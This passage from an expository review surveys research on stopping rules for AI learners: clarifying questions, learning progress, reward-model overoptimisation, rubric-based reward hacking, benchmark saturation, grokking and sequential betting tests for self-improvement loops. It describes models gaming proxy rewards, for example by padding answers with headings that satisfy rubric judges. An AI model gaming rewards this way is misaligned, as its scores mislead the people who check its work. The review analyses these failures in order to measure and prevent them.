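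The user study doesn't test this argument directly, since the robot decided when to stop under all three rules. A direct test would need a group of people who decided for themselves when the robot was ready. The study also used tasks simple enough for people to view the whole policy on a screen and rate it, so it provides little evidence about more complicated robots, whose policies would be harder to inspect.

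The rule also makes strong assumptions: the robot and the teacher describe the world using the same features, the robot correctly translates the teacher's actions into its own, and it can find the best policy for any reward function it considers. Trinh and colleagues say that these assumptions are common in the field and becoming more realistic. But if the robot's model is missing a feature, as in Milli and colleagues' simulations, its actual regret could be high even if its regret is low under every reward function it samples. The user study didn't test this case, because the participants' scoring systems used only features that the robot already knew.

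### Assistants that ask what a person wants

Language-model assistants often receive incomplete requests. Someone who asks for a flight to London may not mention their budget or whether they mind a stopover. The assistant can book a flight now or ask a question first, and it faces the same choice after each answer.

Assistants commonly keep asking questions until their confidence reaches a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replace the threshold with a calculation like the one in the deployment example. The language model itself estimates the probabilities of what the user might want, how they might answer each question, and what they would probably want given each answer. The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts.

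Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. With the same penalty per question in both tasks, the assistant kept asking about the patient for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each condition.

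The table shows the rewards for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of the guessing game and diagnosis as the penalty for each question increases.

| Penalty per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

At the highest penalty, the method did worse than asking nothing, which was the best choice. An assistant with accurate probabilities should not lose on average by following this rule, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The loss therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. The method needs no tuned threshold, but it relies on the assistant's own estimates being accurate, and someone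 still has to decide how much a question burdens the user.

#### Fewer questions, better results

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method called REVOIR, which also allows for the user to correct the assistant after it acts. They tested it on household tasks such as making breakfast for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences. An assistant that other researchers had trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

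REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Extra answers shouldn't harm an assistant that uses them well, so the improvement seems to come mostly from the examples REVOIR had of other users' preferences, which helped it guess what a new user would like. Without them, it satisfied 50–52% of preferences, about the same as the assistant that always asked, but its stopping rule cut the number of questions to an eleventh.

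In a second test, the assistant had to answer ambiguous factual questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with versions that asked questions to reduce their uncertainty, whether or not this would improve the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, these versions answered nearly as well as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, so the extra questions brought information gain but little value of information.

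More reasoning did not replace the calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini worked without REVOIR and decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at higher levels of reasoning effort, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other models. They infer that the models spent the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on considering whether they had understood the question.

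When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including the corrections, while the other methods needed more. Acting first and accepting correction later is sensible when mistakes are easy to fix, as in a paragraph of text, but not when a mistake could delete a database.

These results come from simulated users. In the factual test, language models played the users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it has the same weakness as in the deployment example.

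#### Facts that matter and facts that don't

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models ask the right questions without being given a method for choosing them. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or nurses. A simulated staff member, called the operator, knows several facts that are missing from the records. The model can ask the operator about them before it submits a plan, and is told that its first plan will count.

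Planning tasks are useful for this purpose because a computer can calculate how much each missing fact matters. Tang and colleagues consider a model that must choose one plan without knowing whether a fact is true. They define the fact's importance as the largest loss the safest plan could incur, which is zero if one plan is best whether or not the fact is true. This measures the worst case, whereas the value of information is an average. Many of the important facts have a similar counterpart with zero importance. In one task, it matters that the first vehicle must return by 10:00, but not that the second must return by 10:40.

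The table gives results for four models. The last two columns show the shares of facts each model had learned before it submitted its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Important facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
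| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable. So they could usually solve the planning problem, but they stopped asking questions before they had the facts they needed. The operator would send up to 15 messages, but three of the four models asked fewer than half that many questions on average.

Asking more questions wouldn't have been enough by itself, because a stopping rule can't make a learner ask about the right things. In 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the look-alikes. However, the test was demanding in that the operator answered only questions about specific objects. A model that asked whether there were any other constraints would learn nothing, whereas a helpful colleague would probably have told it.

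The importance of a fact also depends on what other facts the model has. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides has zero importance when the model has only the records, but an importance of 0.14 when it has all the other facts. The importance of the first vehicle's return time instead falls from 0.35 to below 0.01. A model that valued questions one at a time would at first assign no value to asking about the ride limit.

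Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator did this in 7% of its replies. The main experiment used a simulated operator that the researchers had adjusted to behave more like people. People's omissions are a reason for caution about REVOIR's results with corrections, since an assistant that acts first and waits for correction needs users who explain what is wrong.

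### Agents that choose their own goals

Some agents have no teacher or user to question. They set their own goals, practise them, and have to decide when to move on. Researchers often guide such agents by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a goal improves with practice. An agent that follows this signal spends little time on goals it has already mastered or goals that are far too hard, because practice doesn't improve its success rate on either.

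The agent can't know its future progress, so it usually relies on recent progress instead. If *C*now(*g*) is its current success rate on goal *g* and *C*before(*g*) is its success rate some time ago, the signal is

|*C*now(*g*) − *C*before(*g*)|.

Because the signal uses the absolute value, a falling success rate counts too, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. Such a signal might have helped Choi and colleagues' coding model, but only if its goals had included fixing bugs written by people.

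When an agent has thousands of goals, regularly testing its success rate on every one takes too long. Recording results only when the agent practises a goal is easier, but the records go out of date because practising one goal can improve performance on others. Experts can group the goals and track each group, but they have to know in advance which goals are alike.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict its own success rate. The predictor reads a description of a goal and estimates the chance that the agent will achieve it. It learns from the results of recent attempts. Because it represents similar goals in similar ways, a result on one goal also changes its estimates for related ones. The system keeps older copies of the predictor and measures learning progress as the difference between the old and new estimates. The agent picks some goals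 at random and the rest with probability proportional to their learning progress. The random share falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%.

Little-Zoo, the test environment, is a text-based world where an agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and use the plants to raise herbivores and the herbivores to raise carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings that had reached 90% success in every category.

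MAGELLAN's predictions also carried over to goals it had never practised, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert groupings. The method that kept a separate record for each goal had an error of 0.53 because it assumed a success rate of zero for any new goal. MAGELLAN was least accurate about carnivores, which involved the skills that were hardest to learn, with an error of 0.30. The agent was a small language model, and Gaven and colleagues advise against applying the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

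#### When progress falls to zero

MAGELLAN determines when the agent leaves a goal, but the researchers decided when training ended. If the agent had ended its own training once its learning progress reached zero on every goal, it would have stopped too early in one of Gaven and colleagues' runs. After 50,000 attempts, it had mastered picking up objects and growing plants, and its learning progress was zero on every goal, but it hadn't yet learned to raise animals. By 150,000 attempts, it was making rapid progress on raising carnivores.

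Progress is zero when the agent has mastered a goal, when the goal is impossible, and when the goal is possible but the agent hasn't yet succeeded often enough to improve. A high success rate identifies the mastered goals, but the rate is close to zero for the other two kinds, so it can't distinguish them from each other. An agent that has failed 20 times in a row can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate of nearly 14%. If its true success rate is 1%, it needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. MAGELLAN's predictor mistakenly classed a few of the carnivore goals as impossible.

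Knowledge of the task can help an agent rule out impossible goals that its results alone can't rule out. An agent that knows plants need water can tell, without trying, that it won't grow one in a scene that has none. Without such knowledge, it has to keep trying some goals that look hopeless, and how soon it finds one it can learn depends on how it explores. A goal picked at random from Little-Zoo has a 1 in 1,000 chance of involving carnivores, but the method with expert groupings picked a group at random instead, which gave it a 1 in 5 chance. When Gaven and colleagues gave the stalled agent a new set of goals, this method found something to learn sooner than MAGELLAN did. But it had a considerable advantage, because the experts had already put all the impossible goals in their own group.

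## Experiments in which scores stop tracking real skill

An agent that follows learning progress keeps practising while its score changes and moves on when the score stops changing. This works only while the score tracks the skill, and experiments have found four ways in which it can fail to do so.

| What the score does | What the skill does | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Late stop |
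| Stays at its maximum | Still has gaps | Early stop |
| Stays flat | Is about to improve | Early stop |
| Moves up or down | Stays the same | Either |

### When the score rises and the skill falls

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The score is a proxy for what people want. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

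Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how scores stop tracking real skill. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward, or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

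The fitted curves depend on *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n*, this divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score, counted from the original model's, is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's faults undo the benefit. Both differ between the two methods. The peak is where the slope is zero:

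- For best-of-*n*, α − 2β*d* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β).
- For reinforcement learning, α − β − β ln *d* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*. The best choice is then about 148 samples, for a gain of 1. Anything from 7 to 22,000 samples still gives at least 0.75, so the stopping point needn't be exact. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where 61% of the peak gain remains at twice the best distance and none remains at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for 2.7 times as long as is best would erase the whole gain.

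Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. But a learner can't estimate the curve's α and β from its proxy score, because that requires gold scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a method for calculating the best number of samples, but it also needs some true scores for a one-time calibration. Gao and colleagues' experiment also took its gold scores from a model, so it leaves out cases where people's choices don't reflect what they want.

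Scores can also stop tracking real skill when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

More preference data allows more optimisation, but only slightly more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking good answers using *M* comparisons, with a limit *K* on the KL divergence from the original model. They prove that the average gain is at most

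σ √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. So ten times as many comparisons justify raising *K* by only about 2.3, which in best-of-*n* means roughly ten times as many samples.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the height of the peak closely followed the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest reward model, ln *M* itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The fits don't cover where the peak falls. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model against the reward.

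### A stopping rule for a flawed reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It studies agents in small simulated worlds, such as a grid with a goal. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

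The proxy reward and the true reward are two arrows with an angle between them. An agent that starts inside the solid moves along the proxy arrow, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90°. When the agent reaches a face, it can only slide along that face in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the agent further from the proxy arrow, so the proxy reward rises more slowly and the risk to the true reward grows.

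The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the two arrows, and φ the angle between the agent's direction and the proxy arrow. The proxy reward rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The true reward could be falling if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The agent should therefore stop as soon as

(proxy gain per unit of distance) / (fastest possible gain) < sin θ.

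The agent stops when its rate of gain falls below 17% of the maximum if θ is 10°, or below 50% if θ is 30°.

Under this rule, no true reward within θ of the proxy falls before the agent stops. If the rate of gain only decreases, the rule also picks the point on the agent's path with the best worst-case true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it.

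But the rule gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops the agent if any possible true reward would fall, even when most would rise. Suppose θ is 30° and the proxy is rising at 40% of its fastest rate. If the agent continued, the true reward might fall at 11% of its own fastest rate or rise at 80%, and the rule stops the agent because a fall is possible. Such caution makes sense when a fall would be disastrous, but it gives up too much reward when most mistakes would do little harm.

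The rule also depends on a correct θ. If the proxy is further from the true reward than the agent assumes, the result can be as bad as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts evaluate the true reward, so the agent again needs evidence from outside its own score. They also propose that an agent that reaches the stopping point could refine its estimate of the true reward and try to improve further, but they mostly leave this to future work.

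*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy for the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, but an agent with sufficiently limited capability can still do better than the status quo.

### Training against a checklist

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer key. Developers often train models for these tasks by having another language model, the judge, grade each answer against a rubric, a checklist of criteria for that question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way in *Rubric Dropout*. Every 20 training steps, they tested it on separate medical questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge graded the answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so using it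 at every step would be impractical.

The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Ignoring about half raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. It barely changed the peak scores, and in science the model trained without this method still peaked at 67.5%, well above the later average with it. The method therefore makes stopping late less harmful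 but doesn't replace a good stopping rule.

A learner that saw only the training judge's score would have had no reason to stop at the peak. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. The model writes answers with the rubric, and the researchers then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria.

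In four training runs, the signal tracked the score from a panel of three stronger judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With a weak training judge, the training score was still at or near its highest at the end of the run, although the panel's score had peaked much earlier. The signal is promising for a learner that must decide when to stop, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once.

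The signal also can't be expected to reveal faults in the rubric, since it measures how well the model has learned that rubric. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a much more accurate judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% for avoiding errors or other faults.

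### When the score reaches its ceiling

A test stops being informative when the learner can pass nearly all of it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how improving models master the easy items first, leaving fewer and fewer items that distinguish one model from another. On a test with 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, a learner that solves all the easy items and half of the hard ones scores 95%, but it would fail half the time in a job that consists of hard cases.

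Coding tests show a similar pattern. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected set of software tasks, the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Smaller and cheaper systems score between 87.2% and 97.5% on the full set but only between 52.9% and 88.2% on its hard tasks. A learner that stopped at 87% on the full set could therefore be much less ready for difficult work than its score suggests.

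Yang and colleagues' experiment can separate two reasons why a high score can be misleading. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the model trained on full rubrics.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions, training judge | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| New test questions, training judge | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| New test questions, stronger judge | 28.2% | 50.4% |

In medicine, changing the questions lowered the score by about 30 points, and changing the judge lowered it by another 40. In science, nearly all of the drop came from changing the judge, so new questions alone would have exposed little of the problem. The test questions came with different rubrics, and the medical ones were chosen to be hard, so the drop from changing the questions can't be attributed only to their being unfamiliar.

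Altering familiar problems is another way to look for gaps in skill. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that changes to a set of school mathematics problems cut models' accuracy by up to 65%. In its own experiments, however, models handled logical operators with unfamiliar names as accurately as those with familiar names when they had enough room to write out their reasoning. A low score on an altered test can therefore reflect a tight limit on output rather than a lack of skill.

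Models with the same perfect score may also differ in skill in ways that are visible in their written solutions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only correct solutions to problems that the best earlier models had all solved. A language-model judge compared how the models had reached their answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how capable the models were on harder problems. Across 16 models, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than when they assumed every model was as capable as the average earlier one. Three other methods, including one that scored each solution separately, weren't significantly better than this assumption.

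The comparisons were less reliable in mathematics and science, where they did no better than the simple assumption in four of ten periods. They also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and solved problems in a new way. A learner that changes its methods as it improves might be misjudged for the same reason.

Errors in a test can also prevent a learner that has mastered the material from scoring 100%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. In many cases, a model's answer was right and the reference answer was wrong. A learner aiming for a perfect score on such a test could keep practising after it had mastered the material. However, agents given several open problems in theoretical physics fully solved none of them, so mastering the benchmarks did not amount to mastering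 physics research.

### When the score is flat but learning continues

A neural network that seems to have finished learning sometimes improves much later, an effect known as grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 after training small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. One network trained on half the entries in a division table modulo 97. Within about 1,000 steps, it got almost all of those entries right, but it did no better than guessing on the other half. It took close to a million steps to get the other half right.

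The network first memorises the entries it has seen, and later finds a method that works for all entries. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that a general method had developed gradually while test accuracy was flat. Test accuracy rose sharply only as the network discarded what it had memorised. Weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights during training, favours the general method because that method fits the data with smaller weights.

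In grokking, a network's test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy has levelled off, so any rule that stops at a plateau in accuracy stops too early. If Power and colleagues' network had stopped when its training accuracy levelled off, it would have learned almost nothing it could use on new cases. Test accuracy was flat then too, so watching it wouldn't have helped. Even a rule that waited for another 10,000 steps without improvement would have stopped far too soon.

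A network that will never generalise can produce the same flat curves as one that eventually will, so waiting longer won't always work. Nanda and colleagues could detect progress inside their network only because they had already worked out the method it ended up using.

These experiments trained small networks on the same few thousand examples again and again. A learner that rehearses a fixed set of exercises is in a similar position. One that constantly gets new exercises has less opportunity to memorise them, so grokking gives it less reason to distrust a plateau.

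In other cases, continuing past a plateau does harm. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) simulated a computing service on which some training runs exploited a flawed reward while others kept improving. The table compares two stopping rules, one based on the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and the other based on a separate evaluation.

| A run stops when | Harmful runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
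|---|---|---|
| Its training loss levels off | 38% | 25% |
| Its score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row | 99% | 1.5% |

The loss levelled off at a similar stage in both kinds of run, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. The second rule did so well partly because the simulation made the separate evaluation score fall whenever a run went wrong. Real evaluations may be less reliable. The rule would usually let a grokking network keep training, because its test accuracy is flat rather than falling, but it would also let a network that never generalises train indefinitely.

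### When the score moves but nothing was learned

A language model's answers to the same question vary, so its score can change without any learning. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Phantom Gains* by testing the same untrained model twice on 60 competition mathematics problems, drawing 128 answers to each problem both times. In the first test, the model never solved 25 of the problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25.

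Each of the seven apparent gains came from a single correct answer in 128 attempts. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1%, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. If it then tries another 128 times, it has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once. A learner that counts such problems as newly learned will see progress even if its practice has no effect.

Xu and colleagues therefore use a frozen control, an untrained copy of the model that takes the same tests as the trained one. Any change in the copy's results is noise. Requiring two correct answers instead of one initially removed all seven false gains, but comparing every pair of 11 separate tests of the untrained model gave an average false-gain rate of 5.8%. One self-trained model had a rate of 4.8% by the same measure, so its apparent gains were not evidence of learning.

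Their final method combines the 11 tests of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 answers per problem. A statistical test then checks whether the trained model solves each problem significantly more often than the baseline, correcting for the number of problems tested. To check the method, they held out each of the 11 tests in turn and treated it as if it came after training. The method found no false gains.

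The researchers then compared several kinds of training on the same source of practice problems. There were 22 test problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The table lists each run's results in order.

| What the model learned from | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions that matched its majority answer | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
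| Its own solutions that matched the answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Rewards for matching its majority answer | +1.6 | 1 |
| Solutions from a stronger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The stronger model's solutions helped more overall, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because they helped disproportionately with the rarely solved problems. However, the untrained model had never solved 10 of the 22, and the comparison on those 10 was inconclusive. Across all runs, training on the stronger model's solutions improved five of them and self-training improved two. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that self-training seldom strengthens rare skills than that it can't create new ones.

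Self-training also damaged existing skills. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, the model trained on its majority answers lost 88 that it had usually solved before, and the model that used the answer key lost 106. An untrained model tested the same number of times typically lost 8. The answer-key model's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points, so a learner that watched only its average would have missed the losses. Xu and colleagues picked problems near the edge of the model's ability, where losses are easiest to detect, so these figures don't show how much a model would forget in ordinary use.

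The reward-based runs on the competition problems eventually collapsed into endless repetition. In one of them, the accuracy of the majority answers on the practice problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two rounds, while the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

A frozen control requires more testing than many learners could easily do. Xu and colleagues found that four tests of the untrained model were too few to estimate the false-gain rate reliably, and that it took nine to get consistently close to the figure from all 11. They studied only one family of models and ran only three short rounds of training, so longer self-training might achieve more.

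A frozen control does not make a bad test valid either. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the training judge would have kept giving an untrained copy of the model roughly the same score. The trained model's rise to 72% would have clearly exceeded the noise, even though its answers were getting worse.

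## Experiments on stopping rules for language models that improve themselves

A learner that retakes a test until it passes will usually pass, even if it has learned nothing. Suppose it has a 20% chance of passing by luck on each try, and each retest uses new questions. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, so the learner has an 89% chance of passing within ten tries. An untrained copy, like the frozen control in *Phantom Gains*, would do just as well if it had as many tries.

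A harder test only delays the problem. If a learner answers exactly 14 questions, getting them all right rules out an accuracy of 80% or less with 95% confidence. But a learner with 80% accuracy that keeps answering until it gets 14 in a row right will succeed after about 109 questions on average. Statisticians often correct for repeated tests by dividing the permitted error among them, so that with a 5% total, each of ten tests gets 0.5%. A learner that practises until it is ready can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance how many tests it will take.

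### Tests that allow any number of looks

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed tests for inspectors who examine goods one at a time and decide after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep looking. Wald's best-known test tracks how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another, and stops when this ratio is large or small enough. Later statisticians built on this work to create **anytime-valid tests**, whose error guarantee holds no matter how often the experimenter checks the results or when they stop.

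One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet. Say a learner needs an accuracy above 80%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.1 after each right answer and by 0.6 after each wrong one, and declares mastery if the stake reaches 20. For a learner that is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1,

so the bet is fair. For a worse learner, it loses on average. Reaching 20 takes at least 32 right answers in a row, and each wrong answer takes more than five right ones to make up for.

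If a learner's accuracy is 80% or less, its stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if it answers questions forever. The average stake in a fair game can't rise above 1, and it would if more than one in 20 such learners reached 20 and stopped there. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in the 1930s. The stake is also one of Wald's ratios: it equals how many times likelier the answers are if the learner's accuracy is 88% than if it is 80%. A right answer multiplies the stake by 88/80, or 1.1, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 12/20, or 0.6.

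A learner that can stop at any time needs 32 straight right answers to pass, instead of 14. It needs more questions if its accuracy is closer to the bar. A learner with an accuracy of 95% typically needs about 46 questions, one at 90% about 86, and one at 85% nearly 700. A learner at 82% is above the bar but will probably never pass, because its stake tends to shrink. Smaller bets would let it pass eventually, but slowly.

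The guarantee also requires the learner to keep the same stake throughout, because resetting it to 1 after a bad run would amount to retaking the test. This is awkward for a learner that improves with practice. If it gets 20 questions wrong early on, it needs more than 100 right answers to get back to where it started.

### Which changes to keep

In a **self-improvement loop**, a model repeatedly proposes changes to itself or its instructions and scores them. Most such systems keep a change if it raises the score on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses on the same data and reports the ones that look good.

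ZayxShawn tested the comparison with small language models. In each round, a separate model proposed an edit to the small model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. The loop scored every change on the same 40 school math problems. In one experiment, no large improvement was available, but randomness in the models' answers made the scores fluctuate. Under the usual rule, the loop accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest had no net loss.

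The alternative is a betting test for each change. The model answers the same problems with the old and new prompts, and the test ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new prompt succeeds and by 0.5 if only the old one does. The test accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new prompt. With this test, the loop accepted fewer than one change per run on average.

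In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a real improvement. The betting test accepted only this change, while 30% to 42% of the changes accepted under the usual rule were useless or harmful. However, when the planted instruction did less damage, the average gain was 14 points with the betting test and 18 with the usual rule, so a stricter test can miss some real improvements.

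The 5% limit applies to each change separately. If a model proposes 100 useless changes, up to five may pass on average. The test also can't detect effects that don't show up on the chosen problems. And it doesn't determine when to stop, so a model with nothing left to gain could go on proposing and rejecting changes indefinitely.

### Detecting when the gains have ended

Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, use a similar bet to decide when to end the whole loop. Their detector works as follows:

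1. In each round, the current version and the proposed one attempt the same validation tasks. For each task, the outcome *X* is +1 if only the proposed version succeeds, −1 if only the current version succeeds, and 0 otherwise.
2. The user sets a minimum worthwhile gain, ε. In most of the experiments ε is 0.01, which means that proposals should raise validation accuracy by at least one percentage point on average.
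3. The detector bets that proposals no longer do this. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for every task, multiplies it by 1 + λ(ε − *X*), where λ is the size of the bet and can be at most 0.5.
4. It starts an additional stake of 1 in every round, so that losses from early progress don't hide a later stall.
5. It raises an alarm when any stake reaches 20, and the loop stops.
6. It takes the round in which the largest stake began as the round when worthwhile gains ended, and keeps the version from just before that round.

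When λ is 0.4, each task multiplies the stake by 0.604 if the proposal improves the result, by 1.404 if it makes the result worse, and by 1.004 if nothing changes. A round of 200 tasks with no changes multiplies the stake by 1.004²⁰⁰, or about 2.2. Four such rounds in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

The detector examines the proposals instead of the current version's accuracy because that accuracy stays the same whenever the loop rejects a proposal, whether the proposal was far from being accepted or close to it.

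Yin and colleagues tested the detector mainly with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on SkillOpt, a system in which a language model revises a document of written instructions. On the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, the detector raised the alarm in round 4 of a planned 40 and kept the version from round 1. Stopping there used 91.6% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the full run. The kept version answered 82.43% of unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the version chosen by the full run.

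| | SearchQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation tasks | 200 | 200 | 24 |
| Alarm | Round 4 of 40 | Round 4 of 40 | Round 8 of 16 |
| Version kept | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 4 |
| Tokens saved | 91.6% | 89.8% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy before any changes | 77.21% | 84.00% | 14.53% |
| Accuracy after the full run | 82.00% | 98.20% | 33.72% |
| Accuracy of the version kept | 82.43% | 97.40% | 32.56% |

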